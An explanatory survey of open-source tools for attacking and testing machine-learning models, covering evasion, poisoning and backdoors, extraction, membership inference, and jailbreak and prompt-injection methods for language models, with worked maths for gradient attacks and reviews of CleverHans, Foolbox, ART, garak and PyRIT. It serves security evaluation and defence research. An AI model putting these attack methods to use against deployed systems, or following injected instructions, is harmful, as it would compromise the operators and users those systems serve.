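# Open-source tools for attacking AI systems and their use by security teams

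## Attack toolkits and the terms needed to discuss them

Attack toolkits are free software packages that run known attacks on machine-learning models, so that the people who build or defend a model can see how it fails before an attacker does. Researchers wrote the first ones in the 2010s to test classifiers such as spam filters and image recognisers. Companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA released later packages, and much recent work focuses on attacking large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

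A training program builds a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. This works as long as the data the model receives in use resembles its training data. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) point out in *AdversariaLib* that an adversary who deliberately manipulates data breaks that assumption.

### What an attacker can do to a model

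An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) dates the first publications on these attacks to 2004, when researchers fooled simple spam detectors by altering the body of an email. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) gives a general procedure. Many classifiers compute a score g(x) for an input x and label the input malicious when the score is positive. The gradient of g shows how fast the score changes as each feature of the input changes. The attack changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats until g(x) is no longer positive. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files and found them easy to evade.

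Without a limit, such a procedure could rewrite the whole input. Testers therefore often set a perturbation budget, written ε, and accept only altered inputs x′ whose distance from the original x, ‖x′ − x‖, is at most ε. Serban and colleagues list three distance measures that researchers use: L0 counts the features that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. Small budgets make sense for images, where the attack is surprising because a person sees no difference. They make less sense for spam, since a spammer can change every character, and the early spam research allowed that. Serban and colleagues argue that, for security, a large change and a small one do equal damage because the machine cannot distinguish between them.

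Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the data the model is learning from. In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the planted examples teach the model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. The US standards institute NIST (2025) says in its taxonomy of attacks that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but it also lists real cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was online for less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Both attacks were possible because the systems kept learning from new data after release.

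Extraction means copying a model by querying it. The simplest case is logistic regression, a basic classifier that multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds a constant β and turns the sum into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)). Anyone who sees p can compute ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all of them. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes how Tramèr and colleagues used this and related methods against commercial services, including Amazon's. Extraction still works if a service withholds the confidence value, but it can take up to 100 times as many queries.

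Inference attacks target the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. NIST describes one method that takes little compute. Training lowers the model's error on the examples it learns from, so the attacker measures the error on the record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. If the model was trained on records of patients who share a rare disease, a correct guess can reveal a patient's diagnosis.

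Language models made two more attacks possible, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. Attackers disguise a request in an unusual encoding, wrap it in role play, escalate over several turns of conversation, or use a program to search for text that works. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. NIST attributes this weakness to the model receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of an indirect injection, for example after asking the model to summarize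 a web page that contains one.

### What the attacker can see

The gradient procedure above requires access to the model's internals, and testing with that access is called white-box testing. Black-box testers can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does. NIST also has a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. White-box testing assumes an unusually well-informed attacker, but according to NIST it is worth doing because it shows how the system holds up in the worst case.

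Restricting attackers to black-box access gives a model only limited protection. An attacker can send inputs to the target, record the answers, and use them to train a surrogate, a local imitation whose gradients the attacker can inspect. The attacker then builds evasive inputs against the surrogate and sends them to the target. Kumar and Mehta report results from Papernot and colleagues, who did this to three commercial services. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the crafted inputs, Google's 88.94% and Amazon's 96.19%. Those services are long out of date, but the method is still in use, including on language models. NIST notes that attack strings found on openly downloadable models can transfer to closed ones.

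### The practices the tools hoped to join

Security staff already had ways of testing software when these toolkits appeared. In penetration testing, authorised specialists spend a fixed period trying to break into a system and report what they found. Vulnerability scanning, which is cheaper and more frequent, uses a program to check systems against a list of known weaknesses. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems with permission, usually pursuing a goal that a real intruder would have. Many developers also run automated tests at each release and hold the release back if one fails. For AI, NIST uses "red teaming" more loosely, for any structured effort to find flaws in a system, including undesirable behaviour that no attacker provoked.

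These practices don't fit models well. A conventional scanner might look for an outdated component, which is either installed or not, but an attack on a model works on some inputs and fails on others. Tools therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. The evaluator (called a detector in garak and a scorer in PyRIT) is the part of the tool that decides whether an attack worked. For a spam filter, it only has to check whether the label changed, but for a chatbot it has to assess the content of the answer.

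### Four kinds of tool

Suppose a company runs its own spam filter and has just put a chatbot on its customer-service page. One engineer has a week to test both.

An attack library implements published attacks behind a common programming interface, for people who write their own scripts. To test the spam filter, the engineer writes a script that loads the filter, wraps it in the form the library expects, picks an attack and sets a budget. The library does the attack's calculations, typically on the filter's features, which might be a list of word counts. The engineer still has to check that a real email could produce the altered list and still advertise what the spammer is selling.

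An automation layer runs attacks from other libraries through one set of commands. Microsoft's Counterfit is the main example. The engineer writes one connector between the filter and the tool, and can then launch many attacks without learning each library. A person still has to choose sensible attacks and interpret the results.

The quickest way to start testing the chatbot is with a scanner such as NVIDIA's garak, a tool that sends a prepared set of attacks to a model and reports which ones succeeded. The engineer only has to supply the connection details. But the people who prepared the attacks knew nothing about this company, so a chatbot that promises refunds the company does not owe might pass every test.

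A red-teaming framework, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, provides components for building attacks on a particular system, including ways to disguise a prompt, strategies for long conversations and scorers for the answers. The engineer can use it to test the refund problem directly, but must define the goal, choose the components and decide what counts as success, which could easily take the whole week.

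Some packages fit more than one of these categories. The Cagliari library secml (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2019) implements its own evasion and poisoning attacks, but according to its documentation it can also wrap attacks from other frameworks, as an automation layer does.

### From AdversariaLib to 2026

Before the libraries, attack code was usually a script written for one paper and one model. The attack, dataset and classifier were in the same few files, and anyone who wanted to try the attack on something else had to separate them first. Some early packages were nearly as narrow. Kumar and Mehta's list of available software includes textfool, which rewrites text by replacing words with synonyms, and ALFASVMLib, a Matlab library that corrupts training labels, but only against support vector machines, one family of classifiers.

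AdversariaLib, from the University of Cagliari in Italy, had separate modules for attacks, for classifiers and datasets, and for storage and logging. The user described an experiment in a setup file, and a single script then split the data, trained the classifiers, attacked each one and stored the results. Each new attack went into its own folder and used a standard interface. The library could also train a surrogate model to imitate an attacker with limited knowledge.

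Corona and colleagues describe AdversariaLib as the first open-source library for evaluating the security of machine learning against targeted attacks. Their paper dates from November 2016, the year CleverHans appeared, but the software is older. The project's page, SourceForge's *AdversariaLib* (2013), lists a registration date of 1 August 2013. Registration does not prove that working code existed. Better evidence is a January 2015 blog post, Durusau's *AdversariaLib* (2015), which lists the library's features and mentions a broken documentation link. So the claim to be first looks sound, at least against CleverHans.

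In 2016 AdversariaLib still contained only one attack, the gradient procedure of 2013. The paper's worked example alters a handwritten 3 until a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s labels it a 7. This took few changes, and the altered digit looked nothing like a 7.

CleverHans, a library for benchmarking how easily such altered inputs fool models, applied the idea to deep neural networks, the many-layered models that by then dominated image recognition. In July 2017 Kumar and Mehta also listed deep-pwning, billed by its developer as "Metasploit for machine learning", after a well-known penetration-testing framework. Developers were therefore trying to reach security staff almost as soon as the first libraries appeared. Foolbox followed in 2017, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and secml in December 2019. Two months later, *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a survey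 of the field's software, compared toolkits in a table, attack by attack. TextAttack, for language-processing models, came out the same year, and Counterfit in 2021.

Later tools were built to test generative models. They include garak and PyRIT, both described in 2024 papers, and Promptfoo, which runs tests that the user describes in a configuration file. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes a system that puts a language-model agent in charge of the toolkit. The operator states a goal in plain English, and the agent chooses among more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, runs the test and writes the report. The same system covers image classifiers and chatbots, which had mostly needed separate tools. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout model with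 no human-written code, and say that work which took weeks now takes hours. They work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the system, and the result comes from their own case study of a single model, so it is weak evidence about anybody else's tests. They also write that operators using the older tools spend more time building test workflows than probing the target. This complaint carries more weight because Dheekonda also worked on Counterfit.

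### Where the views part

These tools were built for different purposes. CleverHans and Foolbox were meant to standardize measurement, so that two research groups claiming a robust model would mean the same thing. ART and TextAttack were meant to be general, with many attacks and many kinds of model under one interface. Counterfit was meant to make attacks accessible to security staff who had never trained a model. Garak is meant to let non-specialists get at least a baseline, while PyRIT is meant to help skilled testers get more done, because they are scarce. Sceptics doubt that the tools achieve any of these aims, some because they think the tools go unused and others because they think the results are misleading.

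The disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether security teams use the tools routinely, meaning that someone is responsible for the tests, repeats them on a schedule or at each release, and makes fixes or decisions based on the results. Download counts don't measure this. The second is whether a tool's results are reliable, since an evaluator can miscount and a weak attack can make a fragile model look strong. The third is whether the tools test what attackers do. Spammers don't have to keep their changes to a message within a fixed limit (a perturbation budget), and someone trying to steal from a company may get in faster with a stolen password than by jailbreaking its chatbot.

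## CleverHans and Foolbox as measures of robustness

A classifier's high accuracy under attack may mean that the model is strong or that the attack was weak. Suppose two research groups each report that their image classifier still gets 70% of test images right under attack, but one used a good attack and the other made a mistake in writing its own. The second group's figure is almost no evidence of how robust its model is. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who maintained CleverHans in its early years, and their fellow contributors argued that nobody can compare benchmarks without a standard implementation of the attacks, so they wrote a shared library with reference versions of published attacks.

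In the early versions, the user wraps a classifier in a model object, which returns class scores and probabilities in a fixed form. Each attack is an object whose method takes an input and settings, such as the perturbation budget, and returns the altered input. All the attacks work with the same model object, so the user can switch between them by changing little more than the attack's name and settings. Developers can also use the library for adversarial training, in which they add altered inputs to the training data to make the model harder to fool.

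Shared code only makes scores comparable if people run the same version. The major version number of CleverHans goes up when a bug fix changes benchmark results, so readers know not to compare scores from before and after the fix. According to the library's README (copied on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects), users should report the release, the attack and every setting that affects how the attack behaves.

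### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced one of the simplest attacks in the library. The attack uses the model's loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the output for an input x gets further from the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss, whereas the attacker keeps them fixed and changes x to raise it.

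Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. After a small change η, the loss is roughly J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …, with one term for each feature. An L∞ budget lets each ηᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens to the other features. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately, by setting ηᵢ to ε if gᵢ is positive and to −ε if it is negative. This gives the whole attack:

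x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation per input. For logistic regression the method is exact, so no other change within the size limit increases the loss more.

Tiny changes to individual pixels can cause a wrong classification because their effects add up. Suppose a logistic classifier reads a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. For one image its score is 2, which means a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, in the correct class. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.05. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, to −1.92. Confidence in the correct class drops to 0.13, and the classifier picks the wrong class.

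Random changes of the same size change the score far less, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and the signs of the changes are random, the score typically moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The example assumes that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Almost all pixels in real digit images are black or white, so a tool that clips pixels to that range would undo many of the changes, and the score would fall by less.

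Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25. A logistic classifier that normally confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases got 99% of the altered images wrong. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues saw such results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that explanation. The networks in its tests were markedly less linear between an image and its altered version than in random directions. The attack still works, but it relies on the gradient at the original image, which predicts the loss poorly if the loss curves between the two images.

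### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient after each of many small steps, as Biggio and colleagues had done in 2013. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj moves any point that has left the budget back inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.02 and 20 steps, a pixel could travel 0.4 in total, but it can never end up more than 0.1 from where it began. On the linear classifier above, the signs never change, so PGD would finish at the same image as the single step. On a deep network they do change, and later steps can correct earlier ones.

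The choice between the two attacks matters because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness. A better attack might succeed on images where the first one failed. For example, the CleverHans README has a sample sentence showing users how to report a benchmark. It gives a test accuracy of 71.3% under the fast gradient method with ε = 0.3. That is enough detail to repeat the test, but a reader can't tell from it whether a PGD attack with the same ε would leave accuracy at 70% or reduce it to zero.

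The same caution applies to early results on adversarial training. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on fast-gradient examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They trained and tested with the same single-step attack, so the improvement does not show how well the network would resist a stronger one.

### Foolbox and the smallest perturbation

CleverHans users typically set a limit, ε, on how much each input can be changed, then count how many inputs the model still classifies correctly. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) instead defines ρ(x) as the size of the smallest change to an input x that fools the model, and the model's robustness as the average of ρ(x) over many inputs. The Foolbox version of the fast gradient sign method therefore searches for the smallest ε that works, so the user doesn't need to supply one. In the linear example,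 the score of 2 reaches zero when 784 × 0.05 × ε = 2, so Foolbox would return an ε of about 0.051.

This avoids an arbitrary choice in advance between budgets such as 0.1 and 0.3. But an average can hide how vulnerable most images are. If nine images out of ten need a change of 0.01 to fool the model and the tenth needs 1.0, the average is 0.109, although an attacker with a budget of 0.02 could fool the model on nine of them. The full list of smallest changes is more informative because it gives the accuracy at every budget.

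To run a test in Foolbox, the user supplies a model, a criterion for success, a distance measure and an attack. An attack can count as successful if the model outputs any wrong label, outputs one particular wrong label, or leaves the correct label out of its top few predictions. Some attacks need only the model's final decision, which suits them to black-box testing. Users can also combine the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, which helps when the target's gradients are useless.

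Rauber and colleagues write that finding the smallest change to an input that fools a model is close to impossible in practice, and that a failed search can easily mislead people into thinking the model is robust. They advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change from any of them. This was hard in 2017 because researchers had published many attacks without code, or with code for only one deep-learning framework (software for building neural networks). Foolbox offered more than 15 attacks and worked with six frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch.

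That flexibility made the early versions slow. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a complete rewrite, Foolbox 3, that solved this with a translation layer called EagerPy. The developer writes an attack once, and EagerPy runs each operation in the user's own framework, whether PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. The attack can also process many images at once. CleverHans version 4 instead has separate code for each of the three frameworks.

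Foolbox 3 also moved closer to CleverHans's way of measuring robustness. The example on its PyPI download page runs PGD at eight perturbation budgets from 0 to 1 and returns the successes at each.

When researchers share a tool, they also share its errors. The release notes for Foolbox 3.3.3, as reproduced by Safety CLI, mention a fix to a group of PGD attacks that should have used the Adam optimisation method but did not. Everyone who ran those attacks before the fix got results that were comparable with each other but came from the wrong algorithm. In 2017 Rauber and colleagues had promised to raise the middle part of the version number for any change that could affect benchmark results, but this release raised only the last part, so the version number gave users little warning.

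### Defences that passed the usual attacks

The larger problem is that even a bug-free attack can be the wrong one for the model. Researchers had published dozens of defences, and many did well against standard attacks because they distorted the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, PGD has no useful gradient to follow, but other search methods can still find the harmful inputs. Specialists call this obfuscated gradients, or gradient masking.

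The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. According to the history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner had already shown that adaptive attackers could evade ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got past those seven too.

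By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked thirteen defences from the main machine-learning conferences and got around every one. Four of their results show the scale of the errors:

| Defence | Published result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
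| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% accuracy |
| Statistical test for altered images | detects 71.4% | detects none |
| Sparse Fourier transform | over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels | a median of 14.8 changed pixels fools it |

The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Even a slight change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is valid only in a tiny region. Tramèr and colleagues used Foolbox to attack the defence. They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, compared with 40 in the original paper, but the loss fluctuated without steady progress. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations and followed that instead.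 A library can therefore contain everything needed to break a defence and still produce a misleading score if nobody notices why the standard attack is failing.

The defence based on error-correcting codes combines several networks. Its implementation took a logarithm, then an exponential, then another logarithm, which caused rounding errors that ruined the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and changed the loss, their attack reduced accuracy to below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each.

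The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, leaving a ten-class classifier no better than guessing, so the attack must have been failing. An engineer testing a company's spam filter could run the same check by raising the budget to an extreme value. If accuracy didn't collapse, the engineer would have reason to doubt the attack before concluding that the filter was robust.

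Using many attacks, as the Foolbox developers advised, helps only if the attacks differ. Tramèr and colleagues found one defence paper with an impressive list of attacks, but three were close relatives of PGD that would probably succeed or fail together, and each had run for only 10 steps. Another defence had a flaw that could be found without gradients. It used random sampling and misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered digits on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified.

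Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They did report every defence they had picked, however, and the developers of twelve of them acknowledged that the attacks worked. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. This is strong evidence against relying on one fixed attack, but weaker evidence that no program could ever choose and adjust attacks.

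### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences in 2019. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even papers that tried to follow these guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each new defence, and built one called AutoAttack.

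One cause of PGD's failures is its fixed step size. Too large a step overshoots, too small a step gets stuck, and the best size differs from model to model. Its replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size was not cut at the last check and the best result hasn't improved since, it halves the step size and starts again from the best image so far.

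The other cause is the usual loss, called cross-entropy. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct label approaches 100%, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. A developer can produce this effect by multiplying all the class scores by a large constant, which makes the model look more confident without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein took a published model on which PGD was ineffective, divided its scores by a constant, and got a much more accurate measurement from the same attack.

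The new loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. Auto-PGD left one model's accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy but reduced it to zero with the new loss.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and adds two different kinds of attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that fools the model, as Foolbox does. Square Attack uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes for each image. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the best single attack. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under the best single attack but zero under the combination.

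Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published deterministic models, using the same settings for each. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in the exception the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero.

The usual attacks had worked well enough on 36 of the 49 models, where the published figure was within about 10 points of the new one. A well-known model with adversarial training went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and most of the models that held up best used some version of that method. The large errors were mostly for other kinds of defence. Standard attacks are therefore least reliable for new kinds of defence, where researchers most need a good measurement.

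AutoAttack is not a full substitute for an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on the k-Winners-Take-All defence, and Tramèr and colleagues tested an attack designed for that defence. Both teams used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and almost the same budget. AutoAttack cut the accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, mostly through Square Attack, while the adaptive attack cut it to 0.16%. The two teams may have used different networks, since the published starting figures differ slightly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 points. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and say it is not the ultimate attack.

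RobustBench, a public leaderboard, includes both kinds of evidence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it as covering more than 120 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which can reflect stronger attacks. Because every model undergoes the same test, developers can no longer gain a place by choosing a weak one. RobustBench standardizes evaluation more than CleverHans did, since CleverHans provided a shared library but let each research group choose its own attack and settings.

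The leaderboard measures progress on a problem that remains unsolved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but says that it works less well as models grow, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Some other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

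### Who used the libraries, and their condition in 2026

Both libraries were mainly tools for researchers. CleverHans's contributors came mostly from Google Brain and universities, and its README is about benchmarks and academic citation. In 2020, Rauber and colleagues described Foolbox's use by pointing to scientific publications and more than 220 citations. They said people without expert knowledge could apply the attacks, but named no security team that did.

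Neither library is under active development. The CleverHans developers still promise "continual development" in the README, but the latest release is 4.0.0, whose copyright notice dates from 2021. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository's last update as almost two years old and counts no commits (recorded changes to the code) in the year before its tally. The newest conversation on the project's Google Groups mailing list, *cleverhans dev*, is from August 2019. The developers list Python 3.6 with PyTorch 1.7 as their test setup, so anyone installing the library today will probably have to fix compatibility problems.

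Foolbox is in slightly better shape than CleverHans. Its latest release, 3.3.4, came out on 4 March 2024, according to PyUp, which monitors Python packages. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded some activity in the repository in December 2025 but no commits over the past year, perhaps because the activity was outside the main branch of the code. Foolbox had 13,827 downloads in a month, compared with 1,707 for CleverHans in its own most recent count, although CleverHans has more than twice as many stars on GitHub. Stars accumulate over a project's life, so they reflect past popularity more than current use. Downloads are more current, though they include automated installations.

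## ART and TextAttack as general-purpose libraries

CleverHans and Foolbox came out of research on image classifiers and deal mainly with evasion, but many organisations have other concerns. IBM wrote the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) to cover many kinds of model and threat. For example, a hospital that uses decision trees to predict illness from tabular data may care less about altered inputs than about whether the model reveals who the patients were. A University of Virginia group wrote TextAttack to cover language. A company that filters emails needs attacks that change words, which can't be altered by tiny amounts as pixel values can.

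### IBM's case for one interface

IBM released ART in April 2018, mainly for neural networks that recognise images, and later broadened its scope. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which was revised as the library grew, lists nine supported machine-learning packages, including PyTorch and XGBoost, which builds decision trees. A large company may well use several of these, and without a common interface its staff would need separate attack code for each.

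*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM Research's 2020 account of version 1.4, explains that version 1.0 extended the library to tabular data and older kinds of model because business data is often in tables. Version 1.4 added support for the last of four threats, so users could test for evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference with one library.

IBM also included defences in ART. Defending a model usually means attacking it, adding a defence and attacking it again. If the attack and the defence come from different packages, the engineer has to connect them by hand, and may attack the undefended model when the company has deployed the defended one.

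### How ART determines which attacks can run

The user first puts the model in a wrapper, which ART calls an estimator. Every wrapper has a method that returns predictions and a record of the range that input values may take. Wrappers for some models can do more:

| What the wrapper can return | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Predictions | Black-box attacks |
| Gradients of the loss | White-box attacks, such as PGD |
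| Activations (the outputs of a network's inner layers) | Some checks for poisoned training data |
| The decision trees themselves | Attacks and robustness checks written for trees |

Each attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has a list of the capabilities it needs, which the library compares with those of the wrapped model, according to the *art.attacks* documentation. Suppose the company's spam filter is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A forest has no useful gradient, so ART would reject PGD, but the engineer could still run attacks that only query the filter. Those attacks need only a Python function that returns predictions, so the engineer could also use them to test a model on somebody else's server.

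This check can't establish whether a gradient is useful for an attack. A network with one of the gradient-distorting defences described above would pass it, but PGD would then probably fail, giving the engineer a score that overstates the network's robustness. ART can help when the defence cleans up inputs before the model receives them. The user can place such a defence inside the wrapper, and ART then calculates or approximates the gradient through both the defence and the model.

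The common format also lets users chain attacks. An extraction attack returns its copy of the target as another ART classifier. If the copy is a neural network, users can run white-box attacks on it and try the resulting inputs on the original.

### A membership-inference test

Membership inference works because a model tends to be more confident about its training records than about new ones.

Suppose a hospital has trained a model to predict whether patients will need a second operation, and a tester takes 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 that were not in it. Both sets should come from the same hospital and the same years, because otherwise the test might only detect differences between hospitals or years.

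The tester sends each record to the model and notes the confidence p that it gives to the patient's true outcome. For one training record p might be 0.97, and for a similar new patient 0.78. The tester then picks a threshold and guesses "member" whenever p is above it. This amounts to the error threshold that NIST describes, since the usual measure of error is −ln(p), and a confidence above 0.90 means an error below 0.105. The final step is to count the guesses:

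| Threshold | Members flagged, of 1,000 | Non-members flagged, of 1,000 | Accuracy of all guesses | Share of "member" guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 800 | 400 | 70% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 55% | 99% |

The higher threshold arguably reveals the worse leak, because it identifies 100 patients with near certainty. If the tester reports only accuracy, the leak seems almost harmless, because the accuracy is close to the 50% that coin tosses would give.

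The test also contains as many members as non-members, and a real attacker's list probably wouldn't. If the attacker has the records of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, the 0.90 threshold flags 800 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 2% of the people flagged are members. The 0.99 threshold flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half are members. A tester therefore needs to report both error rates and say how common members are likely to be.

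The hospital can then retrain the model with a defence and repeat the test. IBM Research did this with a random forest trained on Adult, a standard set of census records. One defence was differentially private training, which adds randomness so that no single record has much influence on the model. The other was anonymisation, which makes each record look the same as several others. IBM Research found that both made the attack less successful, with what it considered a minimal loss of accuracy. Accuracy on new records was 0.81 with the stronger anonymisation and 0.79 with the stronger private training. A better attack than those IBM ran might still find members.

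### Looking for poisoned training data

IBM announced ART's first defence against poisoning in 2018 at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. The announcement, IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs correctly, except that it reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit. An attacker could plant this behaviour by adding pictures of stop signs with sticky notes, labelled as speed limits, to the training data.

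Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor, because normal test images have no sticky notes. The defence uses the network's activations instead. Suppose the training set has 500 images labelled "speed limit", of which 50 are really stop signs with notes. The network gives all 500 the same label, but it probably relies on different features for the 50, so their activations should resemble each other and differ from the rest. A clustering program, which sorts data by similarity, can separate the two groups, and a person can then look at the images in the smaller one.

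IBM said the method worked well on known backdoor attacks but gave no figures in the announcement. It also acknowledged that attackers who know about a deployed defence can bypass it efficiently, and called dealing with them an important next step. Poisoning defences therefore need the same adaptive testing as defences against evasion. IBM's choice of Black Hat suggests it wanted to reach security staff as well as researchers, though the library had fewer than 300 GitHub stars at the time.

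### The Linux Foundation and the US defence programme

IBM gave ART to the Linux Foundation's AI and data group in June 2020, hoping that AI developers and security specialists would work on it together. It reached the foundation's "graduated" stage in February 2022, according to *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026).

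By then ART also had a role in US defence research. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. The researchers came from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies. They needed a fair way to compare the programme's defences, so they built Armory, a test platform that runs each defence against known attacks in set scenarios. Armory uses ART, and users can change the scenario to check whether a good result still holds.

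DARPA (2021) said that ART started as a way for academics to share work with each other, and that GARD was trying to make it a "definitive standard" for users. In January 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* quoted DARPA's Bruce Draper as saying that GARD had taken IBM's library and "made it better".

IBM later worked with a Defense Department testing programme on a hardened version of ART called HEART. DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page about a conference talk, lists drones and surveillance among the intended uses. This is better evidence of serious use than any available for CleverHans or Foolbox, but it concerns research and specialist evaluation and does not show that any security team tests models with ART at each release.

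### ART's condition in 2026

ART is in better shape than the older libraries. Owotogbe and colleagues counted 74 attacks and 37 defences in it, compared with 55 attacks and no defences in Foolbox. Of the 28 robustness tools they examined on 21 January 2026, ART was one of five they classified as active, meaning that someone had committed code to the main branch in the previous 180 days. pepy.tech recorded 27,716 downloads of *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* over 30 days in June 2026, about twice Foolbox's monthly figure, although the two numbers come from different trackers.

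However, development has slowed. The latest release listed on the same page is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025. In June 2026, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page listed the repository's last change as 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier. Without new code that week, ART would have dropped out of the active group.

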